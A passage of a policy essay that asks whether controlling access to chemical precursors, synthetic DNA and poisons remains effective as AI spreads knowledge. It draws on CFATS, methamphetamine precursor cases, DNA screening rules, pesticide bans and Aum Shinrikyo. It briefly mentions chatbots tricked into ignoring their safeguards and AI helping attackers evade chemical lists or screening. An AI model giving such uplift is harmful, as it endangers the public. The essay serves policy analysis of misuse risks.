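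The programme ended because Congress failed to renew it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before its summer break. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. Four months later, Murray, CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme of this kind for the first time in 15 years. 3E, which publishes news on chemical regulation, reports that party leaders, trade associations and law enforcement agencies supported reinstating the programme, and that there was an attempt to do so through an amendment to the annual defence bill.

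As of September 2026, no such attempt had succeeded. CISA can't require companies to report what they hold, inspect their sites or make them fix weaknesses, so each company decides on its own security. CISA still offers voluntary help, but GAO found that its active staff for chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year and that it had stopped most on-site assessments.

The companies and officials GAO interviewed considered the end of terrorist vetting the most serious loss. Under CFATS, the government checked workers and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which companies can't consult themselves. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting program, but the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, rejected the recommendation.

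CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the vetting for about eight years, or about $4 million in all. That is about $8 for each person vetted and $300,000 for each watchlist match, not counting what the companies spent. A person on a watchlist is not necessarily planning an attack, and the 13 matches don't include anyone whom the checks discouraged from applying for a job. Still, $8 a person is a low price for vetting workers who have access to chemicals that could injure a whole neighbourhood.

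The lapse was a chance to test whether site security makes a difference, but CISA has not assessed the effect of losing the programme and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review.

### What happened when two suppliers closed

Much better evidence comes from illegal drugs. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine production. To measure the effect of this precursor control, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before and after the shutdown. Methamphetamine use had been rising, and drug use normally changes slowly, so a sharp drop straight after the shutdown was probably its result.

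| Outcome | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
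| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | Not applicable |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. Even this very large fall had no clear effect on other crime, although many people expect drug enforcement to reduce theft and violence.

The conditions for supply control were unusually good in this case because two companies held so much of the market. The immediate effects were large, but the market had mostly recovered after a year and a half. Traffickers still had customers and found other sources.

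Later controls met the same difficulty. Congress tightened the regulation of precursors in 1996, according to the federal Methamphetamine Interagency Task Force (2000). A Los Angeles Times commentary that year, *Meth Is Back and We're Not Ready*, said that American precursor controls had worked reasonably well but expressed doubt that Mexico could enforce similar ones. From 2004, American states restricted retail sales of medicines that contain the main precursor. Small domestic laboratories declined, and producers in Mexico supplied more of the American market. When Mexico restricted the same ingredient, those producers switched to other starting materials. By the mid-2010s, methamphetamine in the United States was cheap and very pure again.

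Precursor controls depend on the material being necessary and having few suppliers. Traffickers undermined both conditions by finding new suppliers and using new ingredients. Regulators have started to anticipate such changes. In 2024, for example, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs put groups of closely related chemicals under control together, whereas it had usually listed them one at a time.

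It is hard to say how far this record applies to weapons. Drug traffickers have a steady income from customers, which gives them the means and the motive to rebuild a supply chain. A person planning a poisoning has no customers and usually no second supplier, and each failed purchase is another chance for the police to notice. Individuals and small groups would therefore probably adapt more slowly than methamphetamine traffickers. The methamphetamine market may be a fair guide to a government's weapons programme, which has money and staff and can try repeatedly.

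However, a price increase that matters a great deal to someone who buys a drug every week, such as a tripling, would matter very little to someone who needs to buy a chemical once. Success is also measured differently. A drug policy that halved hospital admissions for a year would have done well. Stopping half of all attempts at mass murder would also be well worthwhile, but the government would still have to prepare for the rest.

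### Whether AI weakens the barrier

Traffickers hired chemists to make their substitutions and did not use AI. In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI could give individuals who want chemical weapons a similar ability to adapt.

Jogalekar notes that police have uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin, whereas he knows of no publicly documented case of an amateur trying to make a nerve agent. He attributes the difference to precursor controls rather than a lack of chemical knowledge. Those controls rely on lists of particular chemicals or classes of chemicals, which states revise slowly. Software from the pharmaceutical industry can search much faster and more widely than the people who maintain the lists, so Jogalekar expects it to help people evade them. Until recently such software required training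 and often an expensive licence, but chatbots have begun to operate similar tools in response to plain-language requests. If he is right, better knowledge can partly make up for poor access to materials, and a policy that controls materials but not knowledge becomes less secure.

Jogalekar thinks AI makes the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable", but he does not predict a large increase in home laboratories.

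His explanation for the absence of amateur nerve agents is open to question. Precursors are hard to get, but nerve agents are also hard and dangerous to make. Amateurs have faced both obstacles at once, so we can't tell from the record how much each has contributed. If the difficulty of the work has been the main obstacle, a way around the lists would help amateurs much less than he fears. Any design from a specialised tool would also need physical testing.

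The CWC's ban and the catch-all clauses also cover unlisted chemicals, but this only partly answers Jogalekar's concern about whether anyone would notice the purchase, because a prohibition does not alert the seller. A seller who knows their customers might still be suspicious, since a private individual who orders specialist chemicals without a laboratory or business looks odd even if none of the chemicals are listed.

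An organised group can look much less odd to a supplier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought chemicals through companies it controlled. The CWC had not yet taken effect, and checks are stricter today, but a well-run front company is still a problem for any system that relies on recognising legitimate buyers. AI might make convincing paperwork easier to produce, but it could also help suppliers check that paperwork and compare orders.

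Jogalekar proposes that regulators use the same kind of AI software to update their lists continually, and that they classify chemicals by their effects on the body as well as by structure. This would make the lists harder to evade. But many medicines and pesticides act on the body in ways similar to chemical weapons, so a list based on biological effect could cover a large number of lawful products and affect their buyers. A longer public list would also give attackers more information, a concern that delayed the listing of the Novichok agents. Regulators could share the most sensitive entries with suppliers in confidence, but the entries would become harder to keep secret as more suppliers received them.

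The disagreement is largely about who can substitute one material for another. States and wealthy criminals could do it before AI, and precursor controls have only slowed them down. The controls have probably worked best against people without expert help, who are also the people a capable AI system would help most. Jogalekar gives no example of someone using AI to make such a substitution, but the models have improved greatly since he wrote in August 2025.

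Precursor controls can be valuable even if determined people sometimes get past them. An attacker who can't obtain the ingredients for a nerve agent might settle for ricin, but no known ricin plot has caused mass casualties. For chemical weapons, then, the second premise is weak for common industrial chemicals and for states. It is currently strongest for individuals seeking classic nerve agents, which is also where AI is most likely to weaken it.

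### Mail-order DNA

Synthetic DNA is the nearest biological equivalent to a chemical precursor. Researchers order a sequence online, and a company makes and ships it. At many of these companies, software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and staff check who the customer is. If the software flags an order, the company investigates why the customer wants it before deciding whether to fill it. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, describes the purchase of synthetic DNA as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality" and wants governments to make screening compulsory.

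*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the American think tank IFP, finds that almost every route to engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. By that account, synthetic DNA is at least as necessary as most chemical precursors. But someone who already has a live pathogen, or who extracts a toxin from a plant, does not need synthetic DNA. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give this as one reason why the funder Sentinel Bio, which has supported screening for years, is starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including live pathogens.

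The number of suppliers is less favourable to control, and the technology is spreading. Microbiologists first built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, at a cost of $300,000. IFP estimates that the materials would now cost less than $1,000. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer no longer has to order it from a mail-order company, and the machine's manufacturer becomes the natural place for a control. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of DNA suppliers and benchtop manufacturers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

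Sellers of DNA can tell legitimate buyers from dangerous ones more easily than sellers of chemicals can, because a DNA order includes the sequence, which often shows what the DNA is for. A solvent seller can't tell from the product what the buyer will make, and has to judge from the quantity and the customer's story. Quantity is of little use in screening DNA orders, because biologists can copy a small sample many times over. Vaccine researchers also have good reasons to order sequences from dangerous viruses, and in those cases a DNA company, like a chemical seller, has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

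Screening software also shares the main weakness of chemical lists, since it looks for resemblance to known dangers. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has invested heavily in screening, acknowledge that technical advances in 2026 have made some current forms of it insufficient by themselves, and that more capable AI agents may make many screening methods inadequate unless developers update them. They expect new software and rules to solve these problems, but say that screening could turn out less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

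### The legal status of DNA screening

Gene synthesis screening has been voluntary for most of its history. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agreed to screen long before any government required it. The US health department's guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that suppliers verify anyone who receives a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records of transfers. An international technical standard followed in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that countries don't have to adopt it.

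On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening that takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher's institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a violation.

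Like a licensing law, the American DNA policy creates a choke point by directing buyers to approved sellers. But it covers only buyers with federal grants, who mostly work in universities and institutes that already supervise them. NTI notes that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and that a supplier serving only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. The EU's explosives regulation, by contrast, is stricter with private individuals than with professionals.

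Other countries have made uneven progress. In October 2024, the British government published guidance for all suppliers and users, including makers of benchtop machines. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance tells suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to ask for updated details every 18 months. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* finds that France has added synthetic DNA to its list of regulated pathogens and toxins without telling suppliers how to screen for it. Singapore controls exports of synthetic DNA because it follows the Australia Group's list, but its domestic law lists only natural pathogens. For the EU, *Closing the implementation gap* proposes a single framework for screening orders and verifying customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection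 point*, suggest that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

That effect would be stronger if the rules covered the whole American market. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter that June, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation, partly because those that screen must compete with others that avoid the expense. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations, and the House has its own bill. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already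 asking the next Congress to enact a combined version. The bills have support from both parties and the industry, but CFATS had the same support when Congress let it expire.

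## Everyday management of poisons

Precursor controls keep ingredients away from people who would turn them into something more harmful. Most everyday poisons are already harmful as sold, and shops stock them because farmers, cleaners and patients need them. States have mostly tried to make these products harder to misuse and to save more of the victims. Their record is directly relevant to the comparison's third premise, that withholding materials works even when knowledge is freely available, because the dangers of products such as rat poison are common knowledge.

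### Arsenic and the sales register

In early Victorian Britain, anyone could buy arsenic from a grocer for a penny or two an ounce. People used it to kill rats and in medicines, sheep dips and wallpaper dyes. Coroners in England and Wales recorded 540 deaths by poisoning in 1837 and 1838, and arsenic caused 185 of them (Bartrip, 1992, *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*). Most of the danger came from accidents, but campaigners for a new law worried more about secret murder.

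Murder by arsenic had been hard to prove. In 1836 the chemist James Marsh published a much more sensitive test, which left a visible deposit if a sample contained arsenic. Experts still got contradictory results at the trial of Marie Lafarge, a Frenchwoman accused of poisoning her husband, and in 1859 a leading British toxicologist, Alfred Swaine Taylor, bungled a later test in another murder case. Bartrip argues that a fully reliable test might have deterred some poisoners, and that the lack of one strengthened the case for restricting sales.

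Parliament restricted arsenic sales in the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851*. Sellers had to record the quantity, the stated purpose, and the buyer's name, address and occupation, and both parties signed the entry. A buyer the seller did not know needed a witness who knew them both. Children could not buy arsenic. Sellers had to colour it with soot or indigo so that people would notice it in their food, although the law exempted some large purchases. A seller who broke these rules, or a buyer who lied, faced a fine of up to £20. The Irish Statute Book's *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* had already required a signed register for small sales of arsenic in Ireland.

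A register of poison sales provides evidence for a court, though it does not stop a sale. The witness rule took away the buyer's anonymity. Colouring the poison could protect a victim even when the murderer was a respectable customer whose entry in the register looked honest.

The act was poorly enforced because Parliament made nobody responsible for enforcing it. Taylor said in 1857 that he had never heard of a penalty under the act, and a few years later he called it "a dead letter". The act also did not cover commercial users. In Bradford in 1858, a druggist's assistant supplied a sweet-maker with arsenic by mistake, and about 200 people fell ill and 20 of them died. Bartrip doubts that the act had much effect on poisoning overall. Enforcement improved after 1868, when Parliament reserved the sale of a range of poisons for qualified pharmacists. Their professional society prosecuted unqualified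 sellers, who competed with its members. American DNA companies that screen their orders have a similar commercial reason to want binding rules.

The Earl of Carlisle, who introduced the 1851 bill, had two worries that people now raise about AI. The government kept the debate short to avoid giving anyone ideas. It also limited the bill to arsenic, partly because a law could "debar the ignorant" from using one poison but could not easily stop knowledgeable people from choosing another. An AI system that explained the alternatives would give that knowledge to people who lack it.

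### Licences and suspicious sales

Britain regulates poisons under the Poisons Act 1972. Before 2015, only pharmacists could sell the most dangerous poisons, and they had to record sales in a register much like the Victorian one. Other shops needed a local licence to sell the rest. The Home Office's *Proposed changes to the Poisons Act 1972* (2013) found that the register did not prevent inappropriate sales and that licensing shops added little protection. Officials estimated that 19,700 shops held licences and that fewer than 20 pharmacies sold the most dangerous poisons to the public. They proposed licensing the people who buy the most dangerous poisons, and Parliament changed the law in 2015.

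The act now divides poisons into "regulated" and "reportable". The August 2024 version of the Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* tells pharmacists to sell a regulated poison to a member of the public only after checking a government licence against photo identification. A seller who skips the check can go to prison for up to two years. Pharmacists must still enter each of these sales in the register. Businesses need no licence to buy regulated poisons for their work. Anyone may buy a reportable poison, such as a strong bleach solution, but the seller must watch for suspicious customers. The Home Office revised this guidance in April 2026 after the requirements changed for all substances covered by the act.

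The duty to report applies to both groups of poisons. Under the *Poisons Act 1972, Section 3C*, a supplier must tell the government about a sale or attempted sale if there are reasonable grounds to suspect illicit use. The section lists much the same warning signs as the EU's explosives regulation, such as an unusual quantity or a refusal to prove identity. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses.

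Ministers tightened these rules after a review that followed the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Since October 2023, sellers have had 24 hours to report suspicious activity, and online marketplaces have had to report it too. The British Retail Consortium's *Response to Amendments to the Poisons Act 1972* had objected that the deadline would require weekend staff and suggested 72 hours instead. The government also made DNP, an industrial chemical that criminals had sold to young people, a regulated poison. *New measures targeting bomb-making materials come into force* (2023) quotes the security minister as saying that DNP and similar products had caused "dozens" of deaths.

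These rules are cheap, but there is little public evidence of how many poisonings they prevent. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) estimates that the 2023 changes will cost about £0.6 million over ten years, mostly to businesses, and puts no monetary value on the benefits. The first review of their effectiveness is due by October 2028.

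### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Researchers know far more about what happens when a government removes a poison from general use. In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people a year, and most of those deaths involved pesticides that farming families kept at home. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages from the 1980s and left less toxic ones on the market. *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022* (Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that the suicide rate fell from 38 per 100,000 in 1997 to 15 in 2022. The paper cites an estimate that 93,000 deaths were prevented, mostly by the bans.

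One objection is that people who can't get one means of suicide will use another. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) tested this with police data from the years after the government banned three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011.

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 | Down 50% |
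| By all other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | Up 2% |
| Total | 18.3 | 14.3 | Down 21% |

Some people probably did switch to other methods, because suicides by those methods were above their pre-ban trend. Even so, Knipe and colleagues estimate that Sri Lanka had 495 fewer suicides in 2015 than if the overall pre-ban trend had continued. Unemployment was also falling, but too steadily to explain such a sudden change. Rice yields rose over the period, so the bans do not seem to have harmed the country's main crop.

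Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025), in *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, also found no sign in hospital records up to 2019 that people had moved to other kinds of poison, although hospital data would miss a move to other methods. Between 2013 and 2016 the government withdrew four more pesticides for reasons other than their immediate toxicity. The share of pesticide patients who died then rose a little, possibly because some people switched from relatively mild products to more dangerous ones that were still on sale. Since 2016 the suicide rate among men has also risen again, through other methods. Bandara and colleagues think delayed substitution may explain part of this, but the country has also been through a severe economic crisis.

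Locked storage at home, a gentler approach, failed to reduce poisonings. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly divided 180 Sri Lankan villages into two groups and gave farming households in one group a lockable container for their pesticides. Over three years there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with containers and 641 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A locked box depends on every household using it every day, and the person at risk may know where the key is. Taking a product off the market avoids both problems because it does not depend on the household.

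### The argument over painkiller packs

In September 1998 Britain limited the pack size of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen). It could not ban the drug, because paracetamol is cheap, effective and safe at normal doses. Average annual deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell 27%, from 212 in the six years before the change to 154 in the six years after.

Researchers disagree about whether the smaller packs caused the fall. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues, 2007) found little evidence that they did, because deaths from other drugs were falling too. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) remarked that readers could be forgiven for finding this puzzling after such a large drop. In 2013 the Oxford psychiatrist Keith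 Hawton and colleagues, using a longer run of data, estimated 765 fewer deaths over about 11 years than the earlier trend predicted. The disagreement is largely about whether to compare paracetamol deaths with their own earlier trend, which makes the limits look successful, or with deaths from other drugs over the same years, which makes them look much less so.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that Scotland, which had the same limits, did not see the same benefits, while calls to Ireland's poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller after Ireland introduced stricter limits in 2001. Australia reduced its pack sizes in February 2025, too recently for a full evaluation, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*. Pack limits most likely help by making overdoses less harmful,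 since overdoses remain very common. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* gives an estimate of 50,000 hospital visits a year.

Together, these studies support the third premise for individuals who act in a crisis. People in Sri Lanka knew before and after the bans that pesticides could kill, and the government saved lives without restricting that knowledge. The bans' success also depended on which products the government removed and what remained available.

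### Tylenol and the sealed bottle

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, that someone had poisoned with cyanide. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles. Police never identified the killer. James Lewis went to prison for trying to extort a million dollars from the company, but prosecutors never charged him with the murders, and he died in 2023.

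In November 1982, without waiting for an arrest, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required manufacturers to put most over-the-counter medicines in packages that would show signs of tampering. The next year Congress made tampering with consumer products a federal crime. A seal costs very little per bottle and lets customers check for tampering themselves, even if nobody has identified the attacker.

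The seals alone did not prevent further poisonings. In 1986 a woman in New York State died from poisoned Tylenol capsules despite the new packaging, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the medicine in capsules that people could open. Later that year Stella Nickell, of Washington State, murdered her husband and a stranger with poisoned capsules of another painkiller. The packaging did not stop her, but a jury convicted her in 1988 under the new federal law.

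The Tylenol reforms are a good precedent for acting before anyone knows exactly who is responsible. They were also unusually easy to design, because the attacks had exposed one specific weakness, the lack of a seal, that manufacturers could fix in every bottle. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators might not find a specific weakness to fix, or might find it in an open-weight model that its developer can't recall.

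### Poison centres and antidotes

Some poisonings will happen whatever sellers and manufacturers do, so states also invest in treatment. A poison centre is a telephone service whose specialists advise on what a substance does and how to treat someone exposed to it. The first American centre opened in Chicago in 1953, after doctors found they often could not tell what was in household products that children had swallowed. American centres now handle about two million cases of human exposure a year. Many callers can safely stay at home, which leaves hospital beds free for those who can't. Britain's National Poisons Information Service mainly advises doctors and nurses. Fewer than half of the World Health Organization's member states had a poison centre in 2023.

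The centres also help detect outbreaks of poisoning. American centres send their records to a shared national database within minutes, and analysts look for unusual clusters of symptoms or products. Doctors at one hospital with two puzzling patients may suspect a rare illness, but a centre that hears of similar cases from three hospitals on the same evening can suspect a common source. Calls can also help show whether a regulation is working, as they did in Ireland.

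Antidotes are harder to supply, because a hospital may never need the most specialised ones and they expire. The United States keeps nerve agent antidotes at more than 1,300 sites, within an hour's travel of over 90% of its population. A country that stores everything in one central warehouse saves money but might deliver the drugs too late. Some poisons have no specific antidote, so doctors can only support the patient's breathing and circulation.

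### Impulse and planning

None of these measures is strong alone. Registers record sales to murderers as well as to farmers, sellers miss suspicious customers, and treatment sometimes fails. But the measures work as layers, so an attempt that passes one may still fail at the next. Four checks that each stopped 30% of attempts would together stop about 76% if they failed independently. If anyone who got past the first check could get past all of them, together they would stop only 30%.

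The second case is closer to what a determined planner can achieve, because one good cover story may satisfy both the seller and the licensing officer. Most of the evidence that restricting access saves lives comes from people who had no such plan. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that most of the patients interviewed in earlier studies had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand. In a Sri Lankan study described in *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm*, 28% of people who bought pesticides to harm themselves were drunk at the time, compared with 0.5% of other buyers. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* describes a later pilot that trained shopkeepers to recognise customers at risk.

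Delay helps people in a suicidal crisis because the crisis often passes. Someone who has spent months planning an attack can wait another week, look for a different supplier or choose a different substance, and an AI system could help with that search. The halving of pesticide suicides in Sri Lanka therefore does not show how many planned attacks a similar ban would prevent. Some murders by poison are not carefully planned, however, and a person who turns to a chatbot in a rage may lose interest if it refuses and the shop asks for a licence.

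Delaying people who plan attacks is useful mainly because it creates more chances to catch them. Someone who had to make six purchases, each with a one in ten chance of prompting a report, would have a 47% chance of prompting at least one. Reporting duties are therefore a better model for governing AI-assisted threats than waiting periods. Some of the warning signs in the Poisons Act would become less useful, because a customer who has consulted a chatbot may be able to explain a purchase plausibly. An unusual quantity or a refusal to show identification would still stand out. AI companies, which have begun to check some of their users, could report to the same contact point as chemical sellers. Police could then link a worrying conversation to a suspicious purchase, although they would also receive many reports about harmless people.

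Forensic science is also a partial model for governing AI misuse. The Marsh test for arsenic made it easier to catch murderers who relied on a death looking natural, and if an AI company has kept records of a user's conversations, they can help prosecutors show intent. Neither does much to deter an attacker who wants publicity or expects to die.

Medical readiness is the control that depends least on what the attacker knew or where they learned it. A poisoned patient needs the same care whether the attacker used an AI system or a library book, and a poison centre can start giving advice before anyone knows there has been a crime. But hospitals plan for a certain number of patients at once, and a government that stocked antidotes based on past poisonings could run out in a larger attack.

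## Knowledge and skill as barriers

The third premise of the poison comparison is that withholding materials works even when knowledge is freely available. Knowledge of poisons largely is, since universities teach toxicology openly. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans support the premise for people who act in a crisis. The premise is harder to judge for planned attacks, because something other than controls on materials may have kept serious ones rare.

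The other possible barrier is skill. Published chemistry leaves out much of what a person needs to know in the lab, so most readers might fail even with every ingredient. If so, governments have benefited from a barrier they never had to put into law.

The effect of AI depends on whether materials or skill was the main barrier. If it was materials, a chatbot that explains chemistry changes little as long as precursor controls hold. If it was skill, those controls have been credited with protection that came from attackers' lack of skill, and AI matters to the extent that it can pass skill on.

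### What the history of plots can settle

Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, argues that for most of history poisoning stayed limited because few people had both access to the substances and the knowledge to use them. In the 19th century, organic chemistry and the chemical industry spread both. By the First World War, several industrialised countries had responded by adding provisions on poison to their criminal codes or their health, food and drug laws. Because access and knowledge spread together, we can't tell from this history which had limited poisoning more.

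Motive also played a part. Zanders found that terrorist groups had mostly shown little interest in chemical and biological materials, and that many supposed cases looked more like ordinary murder, suicide or extortion. Attackers who did use poison usually chose particular victims and had a definite goal. The death toll has therefore been low partly because few people tried to kill on a large scale, and that part can't be credited to precursor laws or the difficulty of chemistry.

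Better figures come from POICN, a database of plots by non-state actors involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counted the plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release a CBRN agent.

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 89 |
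| Attackers actually used an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | None |

More than half of the chemical plotters used a poison, so obtaining some kind of poison was not very difficult. Only about one in twenty of those uses caused 100 casualties. The attackers may have settled for weak poisons because they couldn't buy the ingredients for stronger ones, or because they didn't know how to make or use them. A group that had the materials but still had to supply the skill would help separate these explanations.

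### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s under Shoko Asahara, who came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. The fullest account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project, and his team interviewed former leaders of the group, some of them on death row.

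Materials were hardly a barrier for Aum Shinrikyo. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), the group's purchases of equipment and precursors did not attract the authorities' attention, and Japan had no law against making chemical warfare agents. Money was not a barrier either. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the group was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons.

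In its biological programme, which ran on and off from 1990 to 1993, the group tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. It released its products several times, but no one is known to have fallen ill. One member fell into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek thinks the group most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

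The chemical programme did kill people. Aum's first attack with the nerve agent sarin, in March 1994, failed and contaminated the attackers. Three months later it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. The agency counts 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries, based on the victims who received government benefits. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that a fourteenth victim died in 2020, and Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* now puts the number of injured above 6,000.

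This was only a partial success for Aum, which hoped to bring about the end of the world. The National Academies nevertheless consider its chemistry remarkable, because making nerve agent by the kilogram would ordinarily take the resources of a state. Although Aum had chemists with advanced degrees, an accident closed its production plant in the summer of 1994, and that autumn the group tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart the plant.

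Danzig attributed the contrast between the two programmes to the kind of skill each required. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Aum's chief biologist had little experience with bacteria, and his training as a virologist did not help him much. The study's rule of thumb, quoted in Fox News' *Study*, is that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

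Researchers disagree about what Aum Shinrikyo's failures mean for other groups. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took them as a sign that mass-scale biological terrorism is very hard, since a rich and highly motivated group with dedicated staff couldn't manage it. Danzig was more worried by how long Aum kept trying, which he compared to playing Russian roulette until a loaded chamber comes up. Bleek blames the failures as much on bungling as on the inherent difficulty of the work, and thinks a later group might be less inept.

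Rosenau and Danzig differ on why attempts fail. Danzig's roulette assumes that each failure is bad luck, so a group with a one in ten chance of success at each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a group fails because nobody in it has a necessary skill, its chance at every attempt is close to zero, and persistence helps only if the members learn from their mistakes. Aum's chemists did learn in the three months before Matsumoto, but its biologists seem to have learned very little in years of work.

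An AI adviser could change this, because models now match or beat experts in written tests of troubleshooting, such as explaining why an experiment failed. A trained virologist working outside his field could also understand the advice. AI would have been less useful for Aum's other problems. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and according to CNAS, the group shelved its programmes several times for fear of the police. Yet the police pursued the group laxly and did not confront it even after soil samples taken near one of its buildings in late 1994 showed traces of sarin. The National Academies attribute this largely to a law that protected registered religious groups from investigation. Police work could therefore have stopped Aum regardless of what its members knew.

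Aum's failure with biological weapons supports the skill explanation, because the group had money, equipment and freedom to buy. Its chemical record is less clear. Trained chemists with free access to materials made a nerve agent, though with difficulty. That doesn't show what an untrained person could have done with the same materials, or whether today's precursor controls would have stopped the chemists.

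### Whether a model can teach practical skill

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, but that feel is hard to convey in a recipe. Laboratory workers learn to make similar judgments by working beside experienced colleagues, and written methods leave out many of these judgments. According to the tacit knowledge argument, a would-be weapon maker needs this kind of skill and won't get it from text, however clear or complete.

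Sundaram thinks discussions of biological weapons have often overlooked tacit knowledge. She thinks instructions from a chatbot tricked into ignoring its safeguards are unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon. But she also asks what will happen as AI training becomes more interactive and laboratory work more standardised, since both could make tacit knowledge less of a barrier.

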